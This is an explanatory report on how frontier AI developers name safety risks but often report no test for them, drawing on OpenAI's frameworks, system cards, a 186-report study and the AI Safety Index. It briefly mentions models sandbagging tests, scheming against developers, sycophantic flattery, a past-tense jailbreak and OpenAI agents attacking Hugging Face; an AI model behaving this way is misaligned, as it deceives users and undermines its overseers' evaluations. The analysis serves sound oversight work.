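# Safety risks that AI developers acknowledge but do not test for

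## What it means to name a risk, test for it and report the result

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its chatbot, ChatGPT, that flattered users and fuelled their anger. The company withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that staff had already discussed this risk, but no test in the release process tracked it.

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish two kinds of document about danger. In one, a company lists the severe harms its models might cause or help someone cause, and says what it will do about them. In the other, released with a particular model, it reports how it tested that model. Sometimes a company names a danger in the first document but reports no test for it in the second. Readers usually can't tell whether nobody ran a test or the company withheld the result.

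### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a planned test, with a recorded result, of what a model can do or what it tends to do. These can differ, since a model may be able to write working attack code and still decline nearly every request for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, uses "capabilities" for what a model can do and "propensities" for how it tends to behave (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

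Evaluations come in several forms. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that software can often score. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the model misbehave. A human uplift trial is a controlled experiment that compares how well people do a harmful task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without the model. Any of these can serve as a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. An evaluation is first-party if the developer runs it and third-party if an outside organization does.

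A test's result depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools or extra training. If a model refuses every dangerous question, testers learn how well it refuses but very little about what it knows. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to testing at the model's highest settings, with the best supporting software available, and on a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

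### Safety frameworks and thresholds

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tracks, how it tests for them and what it does when a threshold is reached. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Most of these frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act autonomously. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists other features such policies share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, testing that elicits a model's full capabilities, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

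OpenAI's framework separates the risks that the company promises to test for from those that it only promises to study. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Its three "Tracked Categories" are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI promises to measure these at every release that the framework covers.

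OpenAI lists five more areas as "Research Categories": long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests), autonomous replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. When it announced the change, it said these areas could pose risks of severe harm and that it was still developing threat models and evaluations for them. The company has therefore publicly named eight areas and committed to routinely measuring three of them.

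Each tracked category has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place while still developing it.

This is version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, and it may soon be replaced. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and kept the older framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

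### From a result to a decision

Under OpenAI's written framework, the company first decides whether the framework covers a planned release, which depends on whether the model could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not already address. If the release is covered, staff run a set of automated evaluations. For each evaluation, the company has already set a score that would suggest the model has reached a threshold.

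The results go in a "Capabilities Report" to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The panel may decide whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for further investigation, such as red-teaming by experts or a laboratory study. The scores alone don't determine the decision, because the panel also considers how sound the tests were.

If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on the safeguards and the remaining risk. The panel then makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome.

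OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is a recent example of a developer testing for a named risk, acting on the result and reporting it publicly. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that, based on preliminary evaluations, it could not rule out that the upcoming model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused a significant number of Astra and cyber-related research workloads until they could meet a stricter security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). After more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of strongly defended systems and turn them into working attacks, and it didn't need step-by-step human direction to do so.

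A company also needs a decision like this before internal deployment, the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, which often comes before public release. By November 2026, OpenAI required one safety review before a model moved from research into internal deployment and another before it was released to the public, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI was then holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wanted more time to meet its own safety standards.

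### What a system card contains

A system card, which some companies call a model card or model report, is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. It normally also covers how the developer trained the model and the model's limitations. The GPT-6 Astra card opens with a safety overview that gives the Critical designation first (OpenAI, 2026).

A system card contains only selected information, though. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each Tracked Category and its reasons for releasing the model, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise results to protect safety or intellectual property. For the Research Categories, it promises only summaries of its findings "where feasible". Smaller updates may have no card, since the company wrote in 2025 that it describes its safety testing in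 system cards for "big new launches".

Even when a developer reports a test, outsiders may struggle to judge it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three reports from spring and early summer 2025 against 23 criteria for what a reader needs to know about a chemical or biological benchmark. They chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed at the time. Sixteen of the criteria were met at least partly by one or more of the reports, and the other seven were met by none. No developer included a sample question, gave full details of its elicitation, or stated which result would have proved its conclusion wrong. The sample is small, more than a year old and skewed towards the most open companies.

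### The coverage gap and the five states of a risk

A coverage gap is a risk that a developer names in public but for which it reports no evaluation of the model in question. Even a good test of last year's model does not cover this year's. The definition is based on what outsiders can see, so a coverage gap does not prove that the developer failed to test for the risk.

A reported test may measure a model's propensity to help with something dangerous without measuring its capability to do so. OpenAI, for example, evaluates whether its models refuse high-risk requests about building weapons, including nuclear ones. This doesn't measure how much the model could help someone who got past the refusal, and concern about that capability is why nuclear weapons became a Research Category.

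For any one model, a given risk can be in one of five states.

| State | What the developer has done | What a reader finds in the system card |
|---|---|---|
| Not named | Has overlooked the risk, or has never mentioned it in public | Nothing, and no reason to look |
| Named but not tested | Has named the risk and run no evaluation of this model | Nothing |
| Tested but not reported | Has run an evaluation and kept the result private | Nothing |
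| Tested weakly or under the wrong conditions | Has run an evaluation that cannot show what the model could do, or would do, in use | A result, perhaps a misleading one |
| Tested and reported | Has run a sound evaluation and published the result and the method | A result that outsiders can assess |

A coverage gap is either the second state or the third. OpenAI's update that made its model flatter users is an example of the second, and outsiders know this only because the company explained it afterwards. The third is harder to illustrate because the results are not public, but it does occur. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know how their models did on internal evaluations and that much of this information remains undisclosed.

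The fourth state has a well-documented example. OpenAI's report on o3 included a benchmark on fixing problems in virology experiments, in a version that asked the model to pick one correct answer. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so a reader would have concluded that the new model was no better at this than the old one. SecureBio, the organisation behind the benchmark, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have hit its ceiling. However, SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out, and the question set had changed slightly in between.

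There is no sharp line between the fourth state and the fifth. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six chemical and biological tests but compared them only with the scores of its own earlier models, so readers could not tell how capable the model was. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, they showed that the model had beaten the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is rough for one test because the experts had taken a harder version.

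### One omission, two explanations

Suppose a company called Northlight names large-scale manipulation of users as a severe risk in its safety framework. It then releases a model whose system card has ten pages on biology and eight on cyberattacks but does not mention manipulation.

Northlight's card would be the same whether or not the company had tested how well its model persuades people. The two people who were supposed to design a test may have worked on something else until the release date, in which case the company knows no more about the danger than its readers do. Or the team may have run a trial with 600 volunteers and found that the model changed people's minds more often than paid human persuaders did, only for a manager to remove the chapter a week before publication.

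The two cases call for different judgments of Northlight. In the first, it released a model without testing for a danger that it had itself called severe. In the second, it tested, found something, and did not tell its users or the authorities, so the next question is whether it at least added safeguards in response. The second case also has milder versions. The result may have been reassuring and cut for length, or the details may have been useful to a manipulator, which would justify withholding the method but hardly the fact that a test took place.

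The two cases also need different remedies. A law that requires companies to publish their results does nothing if Northlight never ran a test. If it tested but did not report the results, what would help is an auditor with access to internal records, or legal protection for the employee who wrote the missing chapter, rather than a duty to test. The evidence supports only the claim that Northlight reported no test. A critic who says it "did not test" may be wrong, and the company can then rebut the charge without publishing anything. Northlight could clear this up by adding one sentence to the card that lists the named risks it did not evaluate.

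### The "evaluation gap" is something else

A similar phrase, "evaluation gap", is already in use with another meaning. In the summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues use it to mean that "performance on pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk." In the chapter on capabilities, they write that tests often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, and in the chapter on risk management they add the difficulty of producing reliable evidence in time. Throughout, the phrase refers to tests that have been run but whose results are a poor guide to what happens in use.

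In one of their examples, researchers trained models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models.

A developer has a coverage gap when it names a risk but reports no test for it. The evaluation gap concerns how much the tests are worth. A developer could close every coverage gap by publishing a test for each risk on its list, but if those tests were poor predictors, the evaluation gap would be as wide as before. It could also have excellent tests for three risks and nothing to report on five others.

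A developer can name a risk, test for it and report the result, but still test too narrowly. Researchers have found that putting a harmful request into the past tense can be enough to get round a model's safety training. A developer that tested only direct requests and published a high refusal rate would have no coverage gap for that risk, but readers would still learn little from that figure about what a persistent user could get out of the model.

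## How many named risks have no reported test

Nobody has published a full count, across the industry, of named risks that have no reported test. That would require checking every risk each developer has named against every system card. Two groups have each done part of this work. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, searched 186 release reports for tests on seven social topics, such as bias and privacy. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, but only for nine companies. The two hardly overlap, because Reuel and colleagues excluded fields like biosecurity.

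### Seven social topics in 186 release reports

Between July and October 2025, Reuel and colleagues collected what developers had published when they released a model, including technical reports, system cards, blog posts and press releases. They treated everything published with a release as a single report. The developers include Google, OpenAI, universities and government laboratories, and the oldest model dates from 2018.

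They scored each report on each topic from 0 to 3. A 0 means the report contains no evaluation, or only a generic remark about the topic. A 1 means a vague mention, and the scoring guide gives "We check for X" and "Our model can exhibit X" as examples. A 2 means a concrete result, such as a score on a named benchmark, with little about the method. A 3 means enough detail to understand the test properly or repeat it. For environmental and financial costs, a report can earn a 1 by giving technical details, such as the type of chip or the training time, from which someone could estimate the cost.

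| Topic | Reports that scored 0, out of 186 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 | 50% |
| Financial costs | 100 | 54% |
| Environmental costs | 109 | 59% |
| Unequal performance across groups of people | 121 | 65% |
| Bias and stereotypes | 125 | 67% |
| Privacy and data protection | 154 | 83% |
| Working conditions of data and moderation workers | 171 | 92% |

That adds up to 873 zeros out of 1,302 scores, or about two thirds. But not all seven topics are safety risks in the ordinary sense. The cost of training a model and the pay of data labelers are not dangers that the model poses to its users, so the figures for privacy, bias and sensitive content are more relevant here than the 92% at the bottom of the table.

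The scores involve some judgement. Sixteen volunteers with a background in AI research read the reports, and for 20 of the models two people scored the same material independently. Their agreement was 0.75 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is good enough for a pattern this large, but a difference of a few points between two topics may not mean much.

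A score of 0 indicates a coverage gap only if the developer has named the risk somewhere, which Reuel and colleagues did not set out to check. A score of 1 is better evidence of a gap, but it covers two different situations. The developer may have named a risk without saying whether anyone tested for it ("our model can exhibit bias"), or claimed to have tested for it without reporting the result ("we check for bias").

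Reuel and colleagues do not publish how many reports scored 1, but their figures narrow it down. For financial costs, they give each quarter's average score and the number of models released. Multiplying the two and adding up the quarters gives a total of 100 points. Only 86 reports scored above 0, and giving each of them 1 point accounts for 86 of the 100. The remaining 14 points could have raised at most 14 reports above 1, so at least 72 scored exactly 1.

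The same calculation across all seven topics puts the number of 1s somewhere between about 140 and 280, out of 429 scores above 0. In other words, when a report contained anything at all on a topic, there was somewhere between a one-in-three and a two-in-three chance that it was only a mention. (On the two cost topics, that mention may be a chip type or a training time.)

The scoring guide also had a rule that a report would score 0 if the developer openly disclosed that it had not run an evaluation. The scorers found no such disclosures.

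Outside researchers report their tests in much more detail than developers do, with an average score of 2.64 against 0.77. This comparison favors outside researchers because a developer's report counts even when it contains nothing on a topic, while an outside study was included only if it had tested something. The 0.77 also seems to include material that developers published after release, since the quarterly figures for release reports alone average about 0.56. Excluding the zeros, developers' release reports average about 1.7, which is a fairer comparison but still well below the outside average.

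Outsiders also can't fill every gap. Reuel and colleagues found no third-party evaluations of data workers' working conditions, which is unsurprising because usually only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms. Developers sometimes fill a gap themselves, but late. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after it released the model, when many people had already decided whether to use it.

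Reporting has also declined over time, most clearly on environmental costs. The average score on this topic was 2.0 or more for models released in the second and third quarters of 2022, and below 0.3 for those released in the same quarters of 2025. The average for bias fell less steadily, from around 1.4 in mid-2022 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third quarter.

These averages may mislead because the two quarters of 2022 contain only nine models, and new developers with thin reports could pull down the later figures even if no company had changed its habits. But Reuel and colleagues also compared successive releases from the same developer, and reporting still declined. For example, Meta reported bias tests in detail for OPT and its first two Llama models, but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Meta clearly knew how to run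 such tests, so a lack of methods can't be the whole explanation. Some developers interviewed for the study spoke of shifting priorities.

Google averaged 1.30 across the seven topics, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 0 on every topic for all three of its models. Anthropic scored lower than Meta here but well above it in the AI Safety Index, which mostly covers more extreme dangers, so a company's apparent openness depends a good deal on which risks the reviewer asks about.

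### How the AI Safety Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, is not a neutral party. When it released the Index in July 2026, its chair, Max Tegmark, said that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). One of the Index's indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. However, that indicator does not affect the grades for testing, and the institute leaves the grading to outside experts.

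The institute's staff first collect evidence on 37 indicators, which they sort into six domains. For this edition they used material published up to 3 June 2026, mainly the companies' own documents, plus research papers and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it, while xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not.

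Seven experts on AI and its governance then read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the grades.

The most relevant domain is risk assessment, which has six indicators. Three cover the company's own dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation and human uplift trials. The other three cover independent review of the company's evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws. The grade therefore reflects how well a company tests overall, not what share of the named risks it tests for.

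| Company | Risk assessment | Overall grade | Overall score (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.33 |

These grades come from the Index's table, which its text contradicts in two places. The text puts OpenAI first in risk assessment, but the table gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+. The text also gives OpenAI an overall C+ in one passage, while the table gives it a C. The C must be right, because OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3. Axios also reported a C.

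In the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic and OpenAI each had a B for risk assessment. The reason for the drop is unclear. The companies may be testing less thoroughly, or the experts may expect more than they did in December. The panel also gained a member between editions. As of late August 2026, the institute's website still listed the July edition as the latest.

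The experts praised the leading companies for some of their tests. Two thought OpenAI covered the widest range of risks, and another credited Anthropic with strong evaluations of autonomous research and of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. But the experts complained about the lack of human uplift trials and the thin coverage of internal deployment.

One expert on the panel criticised an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and found "no discussion of how risks are chosen". The panelist wrote that the usual focus was "out of touch with the reality of risks (including death)". If that is right, a company could report a test for every risk in its framework and still miss the harms that people are suffering.

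The claim that companies offer no discussion at all seems too strong to me as a summary of the Index, which credits Meta with giving more detail on how it identifies risks and models threats.

But a company can describe one threat in detail without explaining why it left out another, and the criticism still holds on that narrower point.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the experts often can't tell whether a company is doing poor work or just saying little about it, because companies control what they disclose. The institute also cannot verify what companies claim and has to assume that their official reports are true.

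### Five developers against eight risks

The Index's appendix is more useful than its grades for finding coverage gaps, because it summarises the system card for each company's flagship model risk by risk. The table below uses those summaries for five developers, along with OpenAI's safety framework. It is current to 3 June 2026, so it does not cover later models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the summaries are second-hand, the table also omits any test that the institute's staff overlooked.

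"Result reported" means the developer published the outcome of at least one relevant test. "Named" means the developer names the risk but the summary lists no test for it. "Neither found" means the summary mentions neither the risk nor a test. "Not examined" marks cells left empty because the Index has no heading for nuclear weapons or for emotional reliance (a user's unhealthy dependence on a chatbot).

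| Risk | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) | xAI (Grok 4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Result reported | Result reported | Result reported | Result reported | Result reported |
| Chemical | Result reported | Named | Result reported | Result reported | Result reported |
| Nuclear | Not examined | Named | Result reported, in a combined test | Not examined | Not examined |
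| Cyber | Result reported | Result reported | Result reported | Result reported | Result reported |
| Automated AI research | Result reported | Result reported | Result reported | Result reported | Neither found |
| Loss of control | Result reported | Result reported | Result reported | Result reported | Result reported, on deception only |
| Manipulation | Result reported | Neither found | Result reported | Result reported, on social engineering only | Result reported, on sycophancy only |
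| Emotional reliance | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined |

Of the 32 cells that the Index examines, 28 show a reported result, and it does not examine the other eight. These five companies therefore cover severe risks much better than the reports that Reuel and colleagues read cover social topics. The standard is low, though, because a single test is enough to fill a cell.

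Both cells marked "named" belong to OpenAI. Its framework treats biological and chemical capabilities as one category, in which the company classed GPT-5.5 as High. But nearly all the tests in the Future of Life Institute's summary are about biology, such as fixing problems in virology experiments and designing DNA sequences. OpenAI says it prioritizes biology because a biological attack could do more damage. The gap may be smaller than it looks, since SecureBio and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, ran their own evaluations, which may have included some chemistry.

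OpenAI names nuclear weapons only as a Research Category. Google DeepMind asked Gemini about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons but reported a single verdict for all four, which gives readers little idea of how Gemini did on the nuclear questions.

The Index's own evidence only partly supports the experts' criticism that Meta left out manipulation. Its entry for Meta under manipulation is "Not Mentioned". But under cybersecurity, the same appendix lists tests of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up things like passwords or money. Elsewhere it labels this work as manipulation. So Meta did test one kind of manipulation, though the summary includes nothing on whether Muse Spark could change people's political views or other beliefs.

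OpenAI's entry under manipulation is also "Not Mentioned", and its list of cybersecurity tests includes nothing on social engineering. Yet the published comments criticise only Meta for this omission. Manipulation is not one of the eight areas in OpenAI's framework, so its absence from the system card is not technically a coverage gap, and comparing the two documents would not reveal the omission.

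Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both tested for manipulation. Anthropic tested a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals on two tasks, discouraging people from voting and deepening political divisions. It concluded that a person would still have to direct most of the work. Google DeepMind ran a study with human participants and found that, on its measures of changed beliefs, the odds were up to 3.6 times higher with Gemini than with a method that used no AI. The company judged this to be below its alert threshold, partly because the previous model had done just as well. A result that reaches the threshold suggests that a model may be getting close to a dangerous capability.

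xAI's result is much weaker evidence. It measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found that Grok 4.1 did worse than before. That is worth knowing, but a model can agree with everyone and still be bad at changing their minds.

The experts also said that xAI gave no data on automated AI research, and in this case the appendix supports them. The other four companies all reported some data. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, and Google DeepMind used a benchmark of research tasks that each take a human engineer several hours. It is unclear from the summary whether xAI's framework names this risk, so the cell might represent a coverage gap or, like manipulation at OpenAI, a risk that appears in neither document.

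The label "result reported" covers very different amounts of work. In biology, Anthropic had nine experts try to get dangerous help from Opus 4.7 and also ran long virology tasks. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with groups of people with PhDs. Meta found that Muse Spark was capable enough to meet its "high risk" threshold without safeguards, then added safeguards and released it. xAI reported scores on question sets about biology and laboratory work, compared them with other models' scores, and assigned no risk level.

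It also matters which version of a model a company tested. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each released the same version that went through their final round of safety evaluations. Google DeepMind kept changing Gemini 3.1 Pro after that round, though it documented the changes. Some of the method details in the Index's summary come from a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro.

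The row for emotional reliance is empty because the Index has no heading for it under dangerous capability evaluations. The headings are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI research, scheming and manipulation, which is close to the companies' own list. The Index includes suicides and self-harm that families link to chatbots, but only as past incidents. The institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google. One of its experts accused the companies of defining danger too narrowly, but the Index's own checklist for testing has much the same problem.

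Of the other four companies, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have "Not Mentioned" under all five headings, and Z.ai has it under three. None of the four has published a safety framework. This is a weakness of counting coverage gaps, because a company that names no risks has no gaps to count.

Z.ai's two other entries are also weak. For biology and chemistry, the Future of Life Institute records that the company released the version it had tested, but found no details of the tests. For cybersecurity, Z.ai published a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can find security flaws in real open-source software. Anthropic used the same benchmark to judge how dangerous Opus 4.7 might be, but Z.ai presented its score as a measure of its model's capability and drew no conclusion about risk.

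## How companies decide which risks to test

A company that publishes a safety framework has to choose which harms to include, and then which of those to test for at every release. A risk left out at either step can go untested even if staff remember it and have time to test for it, because the company's own rules don't require a test.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 gives the company's criteria for deciding which risks to test and explains several of the resulting decisions.

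### The five criteria

OpenAI starts with what it calls a holistic risk assessment, which draws on its own research and on advice from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and the US government. If the company decides that a capability poses a real risk of severe harm, it may make that capability a Tracked Category. To qualify, the risk has to meet five criteria, which OpenAI adapted in part from Meta's framework:

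- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the model to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could meet the framework's definition of severe harm, such as thousands of deaths.
- Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those skills using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
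- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it from following.

OpenAI compares each new model with what was available in 2021 rather than with what is available when the model is tested. Help that people could already get from last year's chatbot can therefore still count as new.

OpenAI doesn't publish its reasoning for each criterion, but the framework contains enough to reconstruct most of it for biological weapons. Suppose someone with a basic scientific education wants to produce a known pathogen and keeps failing in the laboratory. Diagnosing the failures used to require an expert, so the risk is plausible if a model could do it instead. The risk is measurable because OpenAI divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from the initial idea to the release, and tests whether a model can supply critical information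 at each one. It is severe because thousands of people could die. The threshold covers the "net new" criterion by comparing a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The harm is also irreversible, since a contagious pathogen can't be recalled once it has spread.

Political persuasion meets the criteria less well. A campaign could plausibly use a model to hold a million private conversations with voters, each with arguments chosen for that person. The risk is arguably net new, since a campaign in 2021 could send a million messages but could not afford a million conversations. It is also at least partly measurable, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both run tests of manipulation. Severity is harder to establish, because changing votes does not directly kill people and would cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage only through a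 long series of later events. The last criterion is debatable too, because opinions usually shift slowly enough for journalists, rival campaigns and online platforms to respond, but an election result is hard to reverse.

### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of the framework included persuasion as a tracked risk, with its own Critical level. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model would have reached that level if it could write content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act.

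In the second version, OpenAI said it removed persuasion because the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". OpenAI didn't say which of the five criteria persuasion failed to meet, though the reference to severe harm suggests the third.

OpenAI said it would address persuasion in other ways. Its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. The company also bans using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigates influence operations that use them. It argued that many of the problems need a society-wide response, and cited its support for state legislation on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

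According to the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), the company "no longer sees mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk". This is slightly stronger than what OpenAI wrote, since a risk can matter to the company even if it falls short of thousands of deaths. But OpenAI did drop a commitment to measure the risk before release. A ban on political campaigning restricts what users may do, and an investigation finds misuse after it has begun, but neither measures how persuasive a new model is before millions of people start talking to it.

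Mowshowitz objected most strongly to the fact that persuasion did not even become a Research Category, which OpenAI would have to study but not to test. He accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI but did not think this excused the company. (He also reported that o3, OpenAI's own model, recommended putting persuasion back as at least a Research Category, which is amusing but not much of an argument.)

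He has a point about the Research Categories. Adding persuasion to them would have committed OpenAI to little more than studying it, which the company said it would do anyway. A risk only needs the potential to "cause or contribute to severe harm" to qualify, and it is much harder to argue that mass persuasion lacks that potential than that it fails one of the five criteria.

### What a Research Category commits OpenAI to

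OpenAI may place a risk among its Research Categories for either of two reasons. It may need to do more research before it can measure the capability rigorously, or the capability may cause no severe harm directly but weaken the protections against other harms. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in tests, is an example of the second kind because it could make the result of a biology test worthless.

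Some of these categories create requirements even without a routine test. If OpenAI suspects sandbagging, it is supposed to either test in a way that overcomes it or assume that the model is as capable as a cautious upper estimate suggests. If a model reaches the High level in any Tracked Category, staff must also write a report on safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. Those safeguards must work despite any ability to undermine them that OpenAI has found in the model.

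The first version of OpenAI's framework had a single category called Model Autonomy, which OpenAI later split into three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category because it could cause a rapid acceleration that would be hard to follow and perhaps impossible to undo. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication became Research Categories because OpenAI thought its threat models for them, or accounts of how they would lead to harm, were not mature enough.

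OpenAI also moved nuclear weapons to its research list, so it has no routine test for nuclear capabilities, even though these weapons are among the most destructive technologies it lists. The company gave two reasons. Much of the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is classified, so OpenAI can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. A would-be builder also needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which are hard to get. The difficulty of getting these makes the risk less plausible, but classification mainly makes it harder to measure.

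### What OpenAI has changed since 2025

OpenAI brought manipulation back in May 2026 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how it complies with new laws. The framework names four "systemic risks": cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The threshold for severe harm is also far lower and covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

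OpenAI did not commit to testing for manipulation. It estimated the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but said it was still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It argued that monitoring after release would often deal with manipulation better than evaluations before release. The document set out three tiers of capability for each of the other three risks. For manipulation, it set out no tiers and described the company's approach as "exploratory".

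OpenAI publicly named manipulation as a risk in May 2026, so a system card for a later model has a coverage gap if it reports no test for manipulation, though the company has already given its reason for leaving that test out.

The reason is stronger for some kinds of manipulation than for others. An influence operation may involve hundreds of accounts posting similar messages, and OpenAI can see that pattern only once people are using the model. But a test before release could show whether the new model is much more persuasive than the old one, which would help the company decide how closely to monitor it.

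In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI announced what Axios called a rewrite of its safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) used the milder word "evolve" and said the company needed to go beyond its current framework. It described stronger isolation for risky experiments, closer monitoring of models during training, and a requirement for more evidence that a model behaves as intended at every stage of training. These measures extend OpenAI's safeguards to earlier stages of development, but the announcement didn't mention any change to the five criteria or the list of tracked risks.

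OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. When it placed Astra at that level in September 2026, it still linked to its April 2025 announcement of version 2. No third version seems to have appeared by November, though the company may have changed its internal rules without publishing them.

OpenAI has also reorganised the people who apply the framework. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical capabilities, and AI self-improvement, who all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

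Those three areas are the three Tracked Categories. This division of work makes sense for running existing tests, but it is less clear who would argue for a fourth category. Formally, that job belongs to the Safety Advisory Group, which receives reviews of the Research Categories and can recommend changes to the framework.

### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind set their scope

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, covers catastrophic risks, which the company describes as harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Its thresholds include help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in fields that affect the balance of power. Anthropic doesn't use a checklist like OpenAI's. It says the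 policy is not comprehensive and that it wants to keep the policy focused on the risks it prioritises most. Other documents, such as its rules for users, cover other harms.

The first report under the new policy has the same narrow focus. In it, Anthropic wrote that it had concentrated on a "small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks".

Anthropic also says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it intends to make a reasoned case about each risk instead. OpenAI sets its scores in advance, so if it publishes them, outsiders can at least ask whether a model reached them. Anthropic's approach lets it replace a test that has become too easy, but it gives outsiders less to check.

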